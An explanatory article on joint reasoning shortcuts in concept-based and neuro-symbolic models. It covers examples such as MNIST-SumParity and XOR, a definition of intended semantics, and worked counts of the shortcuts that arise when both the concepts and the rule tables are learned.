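# Joint reasoning shortcuts: when a model learns both its concepts and its rules

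## Concept-based models and shortcuts under fixed rules

A joint reasoning shortcut is a failure in which a machine-learning model gives the right answer on all its training data while using the wrong concepts, the wrong rules for combining them, or both. It affects concept-based models, which reach a prediction in two steps. A concept extractor, usually a neural network, maps an input such as an image to the values of a few concepts. An inference layer then maps those values to a label. People can read the inference layer, which may be a table, a logical formula or a weighted sum. The extractor is as opaque as any other neural network, so anyone who wants to understand a prediction has to trust that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

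*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses a running example called MNIST-SumParity. The input is two images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the label is 1 if the digits' sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The concepts are the two digits. For images of a 3 and an 8, the extractor should output (3, 8) and the inference layer should output 1, because 11 is odd. The inference layer fits in a table with 100 entries, one for each pair of digits.

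### Why people want readable concepts

By 2009, researchers had built face and animal recognisers around concepts that people chose. Neural networks that predicted answers directly from pixels soon beat them on accuracy, and the approach became less popular. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived it by resizing one layer of an ordinary neural network to have one unit per concept, and adding a training penalty when those units' outputs differed from human annotations of the concepts.

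"Concept Bottleneck Models" tests this approach on two tasks. For knee x-rays, the model predicted ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then graded the severity of arthritis from those signs alone. For bird photographs, it predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and then picked one of 200 species. When the model learned both steps together, its accuracy was close to that of an ordinary network. Its error on the x-rays was slightly lower (0.418 against 0.441, on the scale of the severity grade), but it misidentified 19.9% of the birds, against 17.5% for the ordinary network.

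In exchange, a radiologist can inspect the model and see whether it found a bone spur. If the model mistook an image artefact for a spur, she can correct that value, and the inference layer will recompute the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose substantially. They also noted that editing a predicted concept makes sense only to the extent that the prediction aligns with the true concept.

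Another benefit of concept-based models is that their concept extractors can be reused, provided the concepts have their intended meanings. An extractor that recognises digits can serve in any other task about digits. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) adds formal verification as a benefit that depends on the same condition. An engineer might want to prove that a car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road, but the proof doesn't guarantee this if the model's "pedestrian" concept responds to something else.

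Concept annotations are expensive, though, and much of the later work tries to use fewer or none. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes successors that use language models to generate the concepts, and others that learn soft rules or decision trees over the concepts.

### Supplying the rules instead of the concept labels

Neuro-symbolic models, which combine neural networks with symbolic logic, offer a different way to reduce annotation. In the kind discussed here, a person writes the inference layer before training, and training adjusts only the extractor. For MNIST-SumParity, the person supplies the rule "the label is 1 exactly when the sum of the digits is odd", and the training data doesn't include labels for the individual digits.

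DeepProbLog, a system from 2018, is the best-known example. Its extractor outputs probabilities rather than firm answers, and its inference layer adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that imply a given label. Suppose the extractor gives the first image a 70% chance of being a 3 and a 30% chance of being an 8, and is certain that the second image is a 2. The combination (3, 2) has an odd sum and (8, 2) has an even one, so the model gives the label "odd" a probability of 70%. If the true label is "odd", training raises the probability that the first image is a 3, so the extractor learns about the digits from the label and the rule.

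*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can fail badly at learning the intended concepts even with a correct rule and plenty of data. According to the paper, the general consensus had been that these would be enough.

### The data, the concept map and the rule table

Calling a learned concept wrong requires a correct one to compare it with. Theoretical work on the subject therefore assumes that each example is generated from ground-truth concepts, denoted g. In MNIST-SumParity, g is the pair of digits (g₁, g₂) that people wrote. The images depend on g and on style, such as the slant of the handwriting, which does not affect the label.

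Bortolotti and colleagues make two assumptions about this process:

- A good enough extractor could recover the ground-truth concepts from any input. No image is halfway between a 4 and a 9.
- The ground-truth concepts determine the label without any noise. Each pair of digits has exactly one parity.

Both assumptions are reasonable for clean benchmark tasks, but real data can violate either one. An illegible digit has no recoverable value, and too short a list of concepts may give two different labels the same description. The authors acknowledge both assumptions as limitations of their theory and say that relaxing them is technically hard.

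Two functions now describe everything of interest about a model. The concept map, α, goes from ground-truth concepts to predicted concepts. Formally, α(g) is the average of the extractor's output over all the inputs that g can produce:

α(g) = average of f(x) over inputs x generated from g,

where f is the extractor. In general α(g) is a probability distribution over concept values. If the extractor gives the same firm answer for every drawing of the same digits, α(g) is a single value, and one can forget about pixels altogether and talk about which digits the model turns into which. A perfect extractor has the identity as its concept map, α(g) = g.

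The rule table, β, gives the label that the inference layer outputs for each combination of concept values. The correct table is β*. For MNIST-SumParity, β*(g₁, g₂) is the remainder when g₁ + g₂ is divided by 2. When a person supplies correct rules, β equals β* from the start, and the model only has to learn α.

Training on labels means maximum likelihood: the procedure searches for the extractor that makes the average log-probability of the correct labels as high as possible. The best conceivable model gives every correct label a probability of 1. For a concept map without randomness, this happens exactly when

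β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support.

The support is the set of ground-truth combinations that occur in the training data. The condition compares only labels, so it does not require α(g) to equal g. A model that satisfies it cannot improve further on the training objective.

### A shortcut in MNIST-SumParity

When the rules are correct and fixed, a reasoning shortcut is a concept map that differs from the identity and still satisfies this condition. A simple example in MNIST-SumParity is an extractor that outputs 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. It maps the pair (3, 8) to (1, 0), which changes the sum from 11 to 1, and both are odd. This works for every pair because replacing a digit by its remainder after division by 2 changes it by an even amount, which never alters the parity of the sum.

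This model has merged ten digits into two values, which researchers call concept collapse. It labels all 100 pairs of digits correctly, so neither more training data nor a held-out test of label accuracy would reveal the collapse. Reusing the extractor for addition would quickly reveal it, because the sum of 3 and 8 would come out as 1.

Marconato and colleagues gave a more worrying example in their 2023 paper, in which a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A model that classifies pedestrians as red lights always stops when it should, because the rule treats the two concepts interchangeably. But if the same concept extractor is used in an autonomous ambulance, with an added rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance can drive on with a pedestrian in front of it.

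Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2026 overview that a shortcut does no harm if one only wants accurate labels that comply with the rules, on data like the training data. Shortcuts do harm inspection, correction and reuse, which were the reasons for having concepts in the first place.

Models do learn such solutions in practice. Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on MNIST-SumParity with the correct rule supplied. Over five runs, its F1 score, a measure of classification quality whose best value is 1, averaged 0.99 on the labels and only 0.43 on the digits. When they ran it on MNIST-Add, where the label is the sum instead of its parity, it scored 0.98 on the labels and 0.99 on the digits.

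The contrast comes from the information in the labels, since the two tasks used the same images and range of digits. In both experiments, the model used a shared extractor, a single network that processed each image separately. The training data for MNIST-Add include pairs of equal digits. If the network turns the digit d into α(d), the pair (d, d) requires α(d) + α(d) = 2d, so α(d) = d. Parity labels impose no such constraint, because the sum of two equal digits is always even.

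### Counting the shortcuts

If one restricts attention to deterministic shortcuts, those whose concept map involves no randomness, it is possible to count them. Go through every candidate map α, keep the ones that give correct labels on the whole support, and subtract 1 for the identity:

number of shortcuts = (number of maps α with β*(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support) − 1.

Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under assumptions like the two above, this matches the number of deterministic wrong solutions that achieve the same maximum likelihood as the right one.

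The overview works through the smallest interesting case. Take two bits as concepts and let the label be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. Suppose that all four combinations occur in the training data and that the extractor is unrestricted, so that it can send any pair of bits to any other pair. There are 4⁴ = 256 candidate maps. The label 0 belongs to (0,0) and (1,1), and the label 1 belongs to (0,1) and (1,0). A map fits the labels if it sends each pair to a pair with the same label, which leaves two options for each of the four inputs:

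| Ground-truth bits | Label | Outputs that keep the label right |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | (0,0) or (1,1) |
| (1,1) | 0 | (0,0) or (1,1) |
| (0,1) | 1 | (0,1) or (1,0) |
| (1,0) | 1 | (0,1) or (1,0) |

That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 maps that fit. One of them is the identity and the other 15 are shortcuts. Some shortcuts lose information, such as the map that sends both (0,0) and (1,1) to (0,0). Others keep all of it, such as the map that flips both bits.

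The number of fitting maps grows rapidly with the size of the task. With full support and an unrestricted extractor, each label shared by M combinations multiplies that number by Mᴹ. In MNIST-SumParity, 50 of the 100 digit pairs have an even sum and 50 an odd sum, so 50¹⁰⁰ maps fit, a number with 170 digits.

Training does not seem to find the one good map among the many bad ones by luck. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues used XOR with three bits, where 65,536 unrestricted maps fit the labels. They gave the models the bits themselves as input, with every combination present, and trained three neuro-symbolic systems until they had 30 runs of each with near-perfect likelihood. All 90 models had learned a shortcut, which is about what one would expect if training had no preference for the identity map.

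The formula's result also depends on the support and the set of candidate maps. Every combination missing from the training data removes a constraint on α. Suppose an addition task has only two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. An extractor that turns 4 into 3, 5 into 6, 3 into 4 and 2 into 1 gets both sums right, but MNIST-Add with all its digit pairs would rule it out. Using a shared extractor restricts the candidate maps, and two-bit XOR then has only one shortcut left, flipping both bits. In MNIST-SumParity, a shared extractor must either preserve the parity of every digit or reverse the parity of every digit. Each option allows 5¹⁰ maps, so more than 19 million shortcuts remain.

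The formula leaves out extractors that split probability between answers, for instance by giving two fitting answers a probability of one half each. In systems based on probabilistic logic, mixtures of fitting maps also fit whenever the architecture can express them, so the deterministic count is a lower bound on the number of shortcuts.

All of these counts take β* as given, which is possible when a person can write down the rule, as with parity or a traffic law. Koh and colleagues had no table mapping wing colours and beak shapes to 200 species of bird, so their model had to learn its inference layer, with concept annotations to fix what the concepts meant. Without the annotations, the labels alone have to determine both α and β, and joint reasoning shortcuts can arise. It also becomes less clear what counts as an error. Under fixed rules, a model that flips both bits in XOR is wrong, because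 the person who wrote the rule decided what 0 and 1 stand for. A model that learns its own rule table might use 0 to mean 1 and have a table that accounts for the swap, so we need to define which combinations of concepts and rules are correct.

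## What counts as a correct solution when concepts have no names

When a person writes the rules, the rules also fix the names of the concepts, so the identity is the only correct concept map. A model that learns its rules from labels starts without those names. Its extractor may have ten output units for a digit, but before training nothing distinguishes unit 3 from unit 8. Bortolotti and colleagues call such concepts anonymous.

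Suppose a model for MNIST-Add outputs 8 for every drawing of a 3 and 3 for every drawing of an 8, and reads all other digits correctly. With the ordinary addition table, it would add two images of a 3 to get 16. But a learned table can contain the entry 8 + 8 = 6, with matching changes wherever 3 or 8 is an addend, so that every sum is right. This model distinguishes the digits and adds them correctly. Anyone who compares a few images with the predicted values will notice the swap and can rename the two units. Requiring the map from digits to outputs to be the identity is therefore too strict, because it would count a harmless choice of names as an error.

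### Renamings that the rules can undo

Bortolotti and colleagues ask two things of a correct solution. Each learned concept should correspond to a single ground-truth concept, which they call disentanglement, and the model should label every combination of concepts correctly, including combinations missing from the training data. They say that a model has the intended semantics if there is a reordering P of the concepts, and an invertible relabelling ψᵢ of each concept's values, such that

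α(g) = ψ(P(g)) for every g, and

β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))) for every c,

where ψ applies each ψᵢ to its own concept. The first equation allows the extractor to present the concepts in a different order and under different names. "Invertible" means that no two values merge. The second equation requires the rule table to reverse those steps: it translates the names back, restores the order and then applies the correct table β*. Putting the first equation into the second gives β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g, whether or not g occurs in training. This guarantee covers new combinations of familiar digits. It doesn't cover new styles of handwriting, because α describes the extractor's behaviour only on the kind of drawings that the data contain.

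A two-bit example shows what the definition permits. Let the label be g₁ XOR g₂, and compare two extractors. One flips the first bit, and the other replaces it with g₁ XOR g₂. Both leave the second bit unchanged.

| Ground-truth bits | Label | First bit flipped | First bit replaced by g₁ XOR g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | (1,0) | (0,0) |
| (0,1) | 1 | (1,1) | (1,1) |
| (1,0) | 1 | (0,0) | (1,0) |
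| (1,1) | 0 | (0,1) | (0,1) |

With the flipped bit, the rule "the label is 1 when the two concepts are equal" gives the right answer in every row. It is the XOR rule with the flip undone, so this model has the intended semantics. With the replaced bit, a simpler rule, "the label is the first concept", also gives the right answer in every row. The extractor loses no information, since the XOR of the two learned concepts gives g₁. But the model doesn't have the intended semantics, because its first concept depends on both bits and no relabelling of its two values can turn it into either bit.

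The difference matters when someone uses the concepts. The replaced bit equals g₁ exactly when g₂ is 0, so it detects g₁ correctly half the time, and flipping its output doesn't help. Corrections also go wrong, because changing the second learned concept has no effect on the prediction, even though changing the second real bit always changes the label.

People usually name anonymous concepts after training by comparing the model's outputs with some annotated examples and choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest correlation. If all four combinations are equally common, the replaced bit is uncorrelated with g₁ and with g₂, so correlation can't show which concept to pair it with. Marconato and colleagues note in their 2026 overview that naming concepts afterwards works only if the extractor has already learned the true concepts up to reordering and relabelling. Naming can't separate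 values that the extractor has merged.

### Three kinds of joint reasoning shortcut

A joint reasoning shortcut is a concept map and a rule table that together fit the training labels as well as any model could but lack the intended semantics. The concepts, the rules, or both can be wrong.

Wrong concepts with right rules is a failure already familiar from models with fixed rules. In MNIST-SumParity, the extractor might reduce each digit to its parity, while the rule table contains the correct label for all 100 pairs of digits. When the table is learned, this combination is rather fragile, because the extractor produces only the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), so the labels don't constrain the other 96 entries. Those entries will be right only by luck, or if the training included something besides labels.

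A model can learn the right concepts but the wrong rules only if the training data has a gap. If the extractor has learned every digit up to renaming and all 100 pairs occur in training, the labels determine every entry of the table. But if training omits the pairs in which the first digit is even and the second is odd, a model could read all the digits perfectly and learn the rule "the label is 1 when the first digit is odd and the second is even". This rule fits all the remaining data but is wrong for the 25 missing pairs. Bortolotti and colleagues report that errors of this kind often come from simplicity bias, training's tendency to settle on rules much simpler than the true ones.

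The same gap in the data also allows both parts to be wrong at once, and this is the example that Bortolotti and colleagues use to introduce the problem. The training set contains every (even, even), (odd, odd) and (odd, even) pair. The extractor outputs the parity of each digit, and the inference layer subtracts the second parity from the first:

| Digits | Learned concepts | Difference | Correct label | In training? |
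|---|---|---|---|---|
| (even, even) | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (odd, odd) | (1,1) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (odd, even) | (1,0) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (even, odd) | (0,1) | −1 | 1 | no |

For images of a 3 and an 8, the model computes 1 − 0 = 1, which is correct because their sum, 11, is odd. If the images are swapped, it computes 0 − 1 = −1. Unlike addition, subtraction depends on order, but none of the training pairs shows this difference.

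An inference layer that can only output the labels 0 and 1 couldn't put −1 in that cell, and the training data don't determine which label it would put there instead. If it put a 1 there, the model would label all 100 pairs correctly, but it would still be a joint reasoning shortcut, because it would still have merged ten digits into two values.

Replacing subtraction with the correct parity rule would make all the labels correct, but the concepts would still be useless for adding digits. Replacing the parity extractor with a perfect digit reader instead would make the model worse, because subtraction works only with the parity concepts. For a 9 and a 2, which the model currently labels correctly, it would output 7. Adding the missing (even, odd) pairs to the training data would rule out subtraction, but it would not stop the extractor from merging digits, since the labels depend only on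 parities.

### How this differs from learning a spurious feature

In machine learning, "shortcut" usually means a feature that correlates with the label without causing it. If every training image whose digits have an odd sum happened to have a grey border, a network could predict the label from the border instead of the digits. The standard remedy is to break the correlation, for instance by adding borders at random.

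A joint reasoning shortcut can arise without a misleading correlation in the data. When MNIST-SumParity includes all 100 digit pairs, a model that reduces each digit to its parity uses only information that determines the label, but the concepts it learns are not the ones people wanted.

Relying on a spurious feature can produce a joint reasoning shortcut. For example, a concept that responds to the grey border would give correct training labels but would be the wrong concept. Bortolotti and colleagues note that joint reasoning shortcuts don't have to involve spurious features, and conclude that remedies for ordinary shortcuts won't necessarily work on them. The subtraction example is a mixed case, because subtraction depends on a bias in the data but the merging of digits would persist even if the training set were perfectly balanced.

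### Which names the rules leave open

When the rules are fixed, renaming the concepts goes unnoticed only if it leaves the labels unchanged, so the ambiguity in the names comes from symmetries of the rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the choice of names as a puzzle with constraints. In its simplest example, a network has to assign the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four outputs, using each digit once. The only other requirement is that the first and last outputs add up to 3 and the two middle ones do too. The intended answer is (0, 1, 2, 3), but seven others are also valid, including (0, 2, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0).

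Swapping two values at a time doesn't find all such ambiguities. Takemura and colleagues prove that if the constraints determine the names, no swap can turn one valid answer into another, but they also show that a problem can pass this test and still have several valid answers. Suppose three outputs have the values 0, 1 and 2, and each output must be one more than the one before it, with 2 wrapping around to 0. Every swap breaks a constraint, yet (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are all valid, because one can rotate all three values together. Ruling out every renaming that preserves the whole set of valid answers wouldn't be enough either, because there could still be several valid answers not related by such a symmetry. The algorithm by Takemura and colleagues therefore searches directly for a second valid answer.

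If the model learns the rules, the constraints no longer determine any of the concepts' names. All 24 ways of assigning four digits to four outputs become possible, since the learned rules can compensate for each of them. In MNIST-Add with a shared extractor, the labels determine the name of every digit when ordinary addition is supplied, but if the model learns the addition table, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to name the digits, each with a matching table.

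But these renamings also stop being errors. For example, flipping both bits in XOR is a reasoning shortcut when the rules are fixed. If the model has learned the XOR rule, the same extractor and table have the intended semantics. XOR gives the same result when both inputs are flipped, so the table already undoes the renaming. Under the definition of intended semantics, when all combinations occur in training, a reasoning shortcut is also a joint one only if it does more than rename concepts. Marconato and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they write in their overview that every reasoning shortcut can also be viewed as a joint one.

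The same distinction applies to the driving example from the 2023 paper. The rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" is symmetric, so a model may swap the two concepts completely. If a person supplied the names, the swap is dangerous, because the model will apply an ambulance rule about red lights to pedestrians. If the concepts are anonymous, an engineer has to look at some images to find out which unit responds to red lights before adding any rule about them. But a model that uses one unit for both pedestrians and red lights has a joint reasoning shortcut, because renaming cannot separate the two concepts.

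When the rules are learned, however, the learned concepts can differ from the intended ones in more than their names. Marconato and colleagues give an example with two bits in which the label is 2g₁ + g₂. Each of the four combinations has its own label, so there are no shortcuts if the rules are fixed. With a learned table and an unrestricted extractor, any invertible map from the four combinations to themselves will fit. Of these 24 maps, eight do no more than reorder or flip the bits. The other 16 mix the bits, for example by replacing g₁ with g₁ XOR g₂.

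### One renaming for everything, or one for each concept

The definition of intended semantics gives every concept its own relabelling. Work on symmetries of fixed rules shows that choices like this affect the results. Takemura and colleagues consider a single renaming of one shared set of values, applied to all outputs. That suits digits, but four of the eight benchmarks they test their method on have other kinds of concepts.

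Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, studies CLE4EVR, a benchmark of rendered scenes with two objects. Under its default rule, the objects must match in colour, shape and material. There are two colours, three shapes and two materials, so 12 combinations satisfy the rule. These 12 solutions form 66 pairs, and the solutions in every pair differ only by a renaming if each attribute has its own renaming.

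Applying a single shared renaming requires a common scale for colours, shapes and materials. The most direct way to get one is to number each attribute's values in their order in the configuration file. With that encoding, 60 of the 66 pairs appear to be unrelated. The only renaming left swaps red with blue, rubber with metal and cube with star together. Listing the shapes in a different order may change which pair of shapes it swaps. The example shows that the encoding can determine the answer, though Xu doesn't claim that the shortcut counts published by Takemura and colleagues are wrong under their own encoding.

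Two sensible choices of which renamings to allow can give different answers about which solutions are equivalent. CLE4EVR's rule ignores the size of the objects, which has three possible values. If both objects must use the same renaming of sizes, a solution with two equal sizes can never become one with unequal sizes, so 44.86% of the pairs of solutions are unrelated. If each object can have its own renaming, all the pairs are related. Xu treats this as a modelling choice and ties it to the architecture, because a network shared between objects can only rename their values in the same way, while separate networks can rename them independently.

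Suppose a model for MNIST-Add uses a separate network for each image. The first network might label a 3 as "8" while the second labels it as "5". A learned table can undo this, so the model still counts as having the intended semantics. But a person reading its concepts has to translate each network's labels separately, and can't infer that two digits are equal from equal predicted values. Sharing one extractor between the images avoids this inconvenience.

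### Which concepts are the true ones

Everything so far takes the ground-truth concepts as given. For MNIST-SumParity, the obvious choice is the pair of digits, but one could also choose their parities. An image determines the parities, and the parities determine the label, so this choice satisfies both assumptions that Bortolotti and colleagues make about the data. An extractor that outputs parities is then perfect, and with the XOR rule it has the intended semantics. The model that subtracts parities has the wrong concepts and the wrong rule if the true concepts are digits, but only the wrong rule if they are parities.

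The assumptions even allow a vocabulary whose only concept is "the sum is odd". This concept is the label itself, so the correct rule copies it. Any model that predicts the concept accurately then has the intended semantics, although its concept layer explains nothing.

Sometimes, also, neither of two descriptions is finer than the other. In the two-bit example, the concepts could instead be h₁ = g₁ XOR g₂ and h₂ = g₂. Someone who takes g₁ and g₂ as the true concepts will call h₁ an illegitimate mixture. But g₁ = h₁ XOR h₂, so someone who takes h₁ and h₂ as the true concepts will say the same about g₁. Both pairs contain the same information and predict every label, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer one over the other.

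Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge that several vocabularies at different levels of abstraction may be valid for one task, and that the choice affects how many joint reasoning shortcuts the task has. A finer vocabulary can increase the number, and a coarser one may reduce it. Their assumptions rule out vocabularies that are too small to determine the label, or so arbitrary that the input may not determine the concepts.

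This dependence is a weakness if one hopes to use the definition to discover the right concepts. It is much less of a problem if the intended use determines the vocabulary. Someone who wants to reuse an extractor for addition needs digits, and someone who builds an ambulance needs to distinguish pedestrians from red lights. The question of whether a model has learned those concepts then has a definite answer. But the person has to choose the vocabulary, because they can't get it from the labels.

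The theory also assumes that the model has exactly the same set of possible concept values as the ground truth. In practice, someone who builds a bird classifier without annotations has to guess how many concepts to provide. With too few values, the model can't represent all the true distinctions, so it can never have the intended semantics, however accurate its labels are. With too many, it might use one value for a 7 with a crossbar and another for a 7 without. This loses no information, and a rule table could treat the two values alike, but the definition doesn't allow it because each digit must correspond to a single learned value. Marconato and colleagues describe the case of mismatched sets of values as unexplored, and they expect it to make shortcuts more common.

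## How many unintended solutions a learned rule table adds

Once a person has chosen the ground-truth concepts, researchers can count a task's joint reasoning shortcuts before training any model. Bortolotti and colleagues extended the fixed-rule count to learned rules and found far more shortcuts. MNIST-SumParity restricted to the digits 0 to 3 has 63 shortcuts when a person supplies the rule and 110,592 when the model learns it. Nearly all the difference comes from entries in the rule table that the model never uses.

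### The counting theorem

The count covers only deterministic shortcuts, so the rule table, like the concept map, gives one definite output for each combination. Under the same two assumptions about the data as before, the theorem gives

number of joint shortcuts = (number of pairs (α, β) with β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support) − (number of intended pairs).

Getting the first number now requires trying every concept map with every possible rule table. The second number is how many of the pairs that fit have the intended semantics.

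Each renaming of the concepts has exactly one table that undoes it, so there are as many intended pairs as renamings. A concept with v values has v! relabellings, and concepts with the same number of values can also be swapped. In Clevr, a collection of computer-generated scenes, each object has one of eight colours, three shapes, two materials and two sizes. The values can be relabelled in 8! × 3! × 2! × 2! = 967,680 ways. Material and size both have two values, so they can be swapped, which doubles the number to 1,935,360.

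If a person fixes the table at β*, only the concept map can vary, so the first number becomes the number of maps that fit the correct rules. The person has also fixed the names, so the identity is the only intended map and the second number is 1. Bortolotti and colleagues state this as a corollary, and Marconato and colleagues proved the same formula for fixed rules in 2023.

### Two bits

The calculations from here on apply the theorem by hand and are not published results. The smallest useful case is XOR with two bits, where the training data contains all four combinations and the extractor can map each pair of bits to any pair.

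The rule table has four cells, each containing 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible tables. Two of the four inputs have the label 0, and the extractor can send each of them to any cell that contains a 0. The same goes for the two inputs with the label 1. A table with k zeros therefore has k² × (4 − k)² fitting concept maps:

| Zeros in the table | Number of tables | Fitting maps for each table | Pairs |
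|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 36 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 96 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 36 |

Tables that contain only zeros or only ones can't fit, which leaves 168 fitting pairs. Of these, 2! × 2! × 2! = 8 are intended, because either bit can be flipped and the two can be exchanged. So there are 160 joint shortcuts, compared with 15 under fixed rules.

The correct XOR table is one of the six tables with two zeros, and the 16 maps that fit it are the same ones counted when the rule was fixed. The 160 joint shortcuts include 12 of the 15 shortcuts from that earlier count. The other three (exchanging the bits, flipping both, or doing both) only rename or reorder the concepts, so they no longer count as shortcuts. The remaining 148 joint shortcuts use tables other than XOR.

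### Digit parity with a shared extractor

For digits, most systems use a shared extractor instead. Suppose MNIST-SumParity uses n digit values, 0 to n − 1, and all pairs occur in training.

The network can't reach perfect accuracy if it gives the same output for an even digit and an odd one. If it gave the same output for 2 and 3, the pairs (2, 2) and (2, 3) would lead to the same cell of the rule table, but they need different labels. Any network that avoids this can reach perfect accuracy with a suitable table.

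The more concept values the network merges, the more rule tables fit the labels. If the network uses m different output values, pairs of images can reach m² of the table's n² cells, and the labels determine what those cells contain. Each of the other n² − m² cells can contain either 0 or 1 without affecting any prediction, so 2^(n² − m²) tables fit.

The published counts also allow the two outputs to trade places, so that the first learned concept describes the second image. This doubles the number of fitting pairs. There are n! ways to rename the digits, also doubled, so the result is

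number of joint shortcuts = 2 × (sum of 2^(n² − m²) over all networks that never merge an even digit with an odd one) − 2 × n!

With three digit values, the network can merge 0 with 2 or keep all three apart. If it merges them, it can choose its two output values in 3 × 2 = 6 ways, and each choice allows 2⁵ = 32 tables. If it keeps them apart, it can name the digits in 3! = 6 ways, each with one table. The total is 6 × 32 + 6 = 198. Doubling it and subtracting the 12 intended pairs gives 384 joint shortcuts, compared with 11 under the fixed parity rule.

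Four digit values allow four patterns. The concept maps in this table include the doubling:

| Digits that the network merges | Concept maps | Tables for each map | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 1 | 48 |
| 0 with 2 | 48 | 128 | 6,144 |
| 1 with 3 | 48 | 128 | 6,144 |
| 0 with 2, and 1 with 3 | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 |

The 48 pairs in the first row are the intended ones. The others add up to 110,592.

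The theorem's general formula would give 2 × (n!)² intended pairs because it lets each position have its own names for the digits. A shared extractor must use the same names in every position, so it has only 2 × n! intended pairs. In MNIST-Add, where the labels are sums and a shared network can't merge any digits, there are 2 × 10! fitting pairs. Subtracting 2 × 10! intended pairs leaves zero shortcuts, whereas subtracting 2 × (10!)² would leave a negative number. The zero agrees with the statement by Bortolotti and colleagues that MNIST-Add has no joint shortcuts when the model processes the digits separately.

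### The published numbers

Listing all the pairs quickly becomes impossible, so researchers use software. The tool countrss, which *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) introduced for fixed rules, turns the problem into a logical formula. The formula has a yes-or-no variable for each way a true value could map to a learned one, such as "the network turns 3 into 1". Its constraints require each true value to map to exactly one learned value and the resulting labels to be correct. Each way to satisfy the formula is one fitting map. For learned rules, the contents of the table have to vary as well.

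Counting the solutions of a logical formula is called model counting. The tool can do it exactly, or approximately for harder tasks. For their joint counts, Bortolotti and colleagues used an approximate counter called ApproxMC. It adds random constraints that each remove about half of the solutions until few enough are left to count, then scales the result back up. According to *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013), which introduced the method, the true number lies within a chosen factor of the estimate with a chosen probability. The paper's tests used a factor of 1.75, which is imprecise for most purposes but good enough for comparing thousands with billions.

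Bortolotti and colleagues report estimates for MNIST-SumParity from N = 3 to N = 8. They describe N = 4 as digits in the range [0, 4], with 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100 thousand joint ones. That range contains five digits, for which the exact counts are 359 and about 116 million. The reported figures instead fit a range of four digits, if the 64 includes the identity map. If N is the number of digits in the range, the exact joint counts all fall within the error margins of the published estimates.

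These are the exact results for the same sizes, and for all ten digits:

| Digit values | Shortcuts, fixed rule | Joint shortcuts | Ignoring unused cells | Ways of merging digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 63 | 110,592 | 120 | 3 |
| 5 | 359 | 115,834,880 | 1,480 | 9 |
| 6 | 2,915 | 4.6 × 10¹¹ | 18,060 | 24 |
| 7 | 24,191 | 8.0 × 10¹⁵ | 273,084 | 74 |
| 8 | 262,143 | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | 4,354,000 | 224 |
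| 10 | 39,062,499 | 1.8 × 10³² | 1,660,269,780 | 2,703 |

Even these counts leave out shortcuts in which the extractor mixes information from the two images. As Marconato and colleagues note in their overview, the tool assumes that each learned concept depends on only one true concept, because otherwise the formula would be far too large for current software. With ten digits, a shared extractor needs 10 × 10 = 100 variables for its arrows, while an unrestricted one would need 100 × 100 = 10,000.

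The count also requires knowing β* and the support. Researchers know both for a benchmark they built, but someone who lets a model learn its rules often has no correct table to put into the formula.

### What the large numbers consist of

The network that reduces four digits to their parities uses four of the 16 cells in its rule table. The other 12 can contain anything, and the theorem counts each of the 4,096 ways to fill them as a separate shortcut. Yet these models share the same extractor and agree on the label of every image of the kind found in the data.

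If tables that differ only in unused cells are counted as one, the 110,592 joint shortcuts shrink to 120, the number of concept maps that merge something. Bortolotti and colleagues also estimated this reduced number, at 127 ± 6. The exact value is just outside that margin but well within the accuracy one can expect from an approximate counter.

Most of the 120 maps are still copies of each other with the outputs renamed. For example, a network that outputs 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones makes the same mistake as one that outputs 3 for even digits and 2 for odd ones. Counting such copies once leaves only the three patterns of merging in the four-digit table: 0 with 2, 1 with 3, or both. For all ten digits, there are 52 ways to divide the five even digits into groups and 52 ways to divide the five odd ones. One of the 52 × 52 combinations keeps every digit separate, so 2,703 of the 1.8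 × 10³² shortcuts are distinct up to renaming.

All these patterns can already occur when a person supplies the parity rule. So if all the digit pairs appear in training, learning the table adds no new way for a shared extractor to confuse the digits. The comparison between 63 and 110,592 is also misleading because 15 of the 63 shortcuts under the fixed rule only rename or reorder the concepts, which isn't an error when the rules are learned.

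This can even make the joint count smaller than the count under the fixed rule. If the only digits are 0 and 1, MNIST-SumParity is XOR with a shared extractor. If the outputs can trade places, it has three shortcuts under the fixed rule, all renamings, and none with a learned table.

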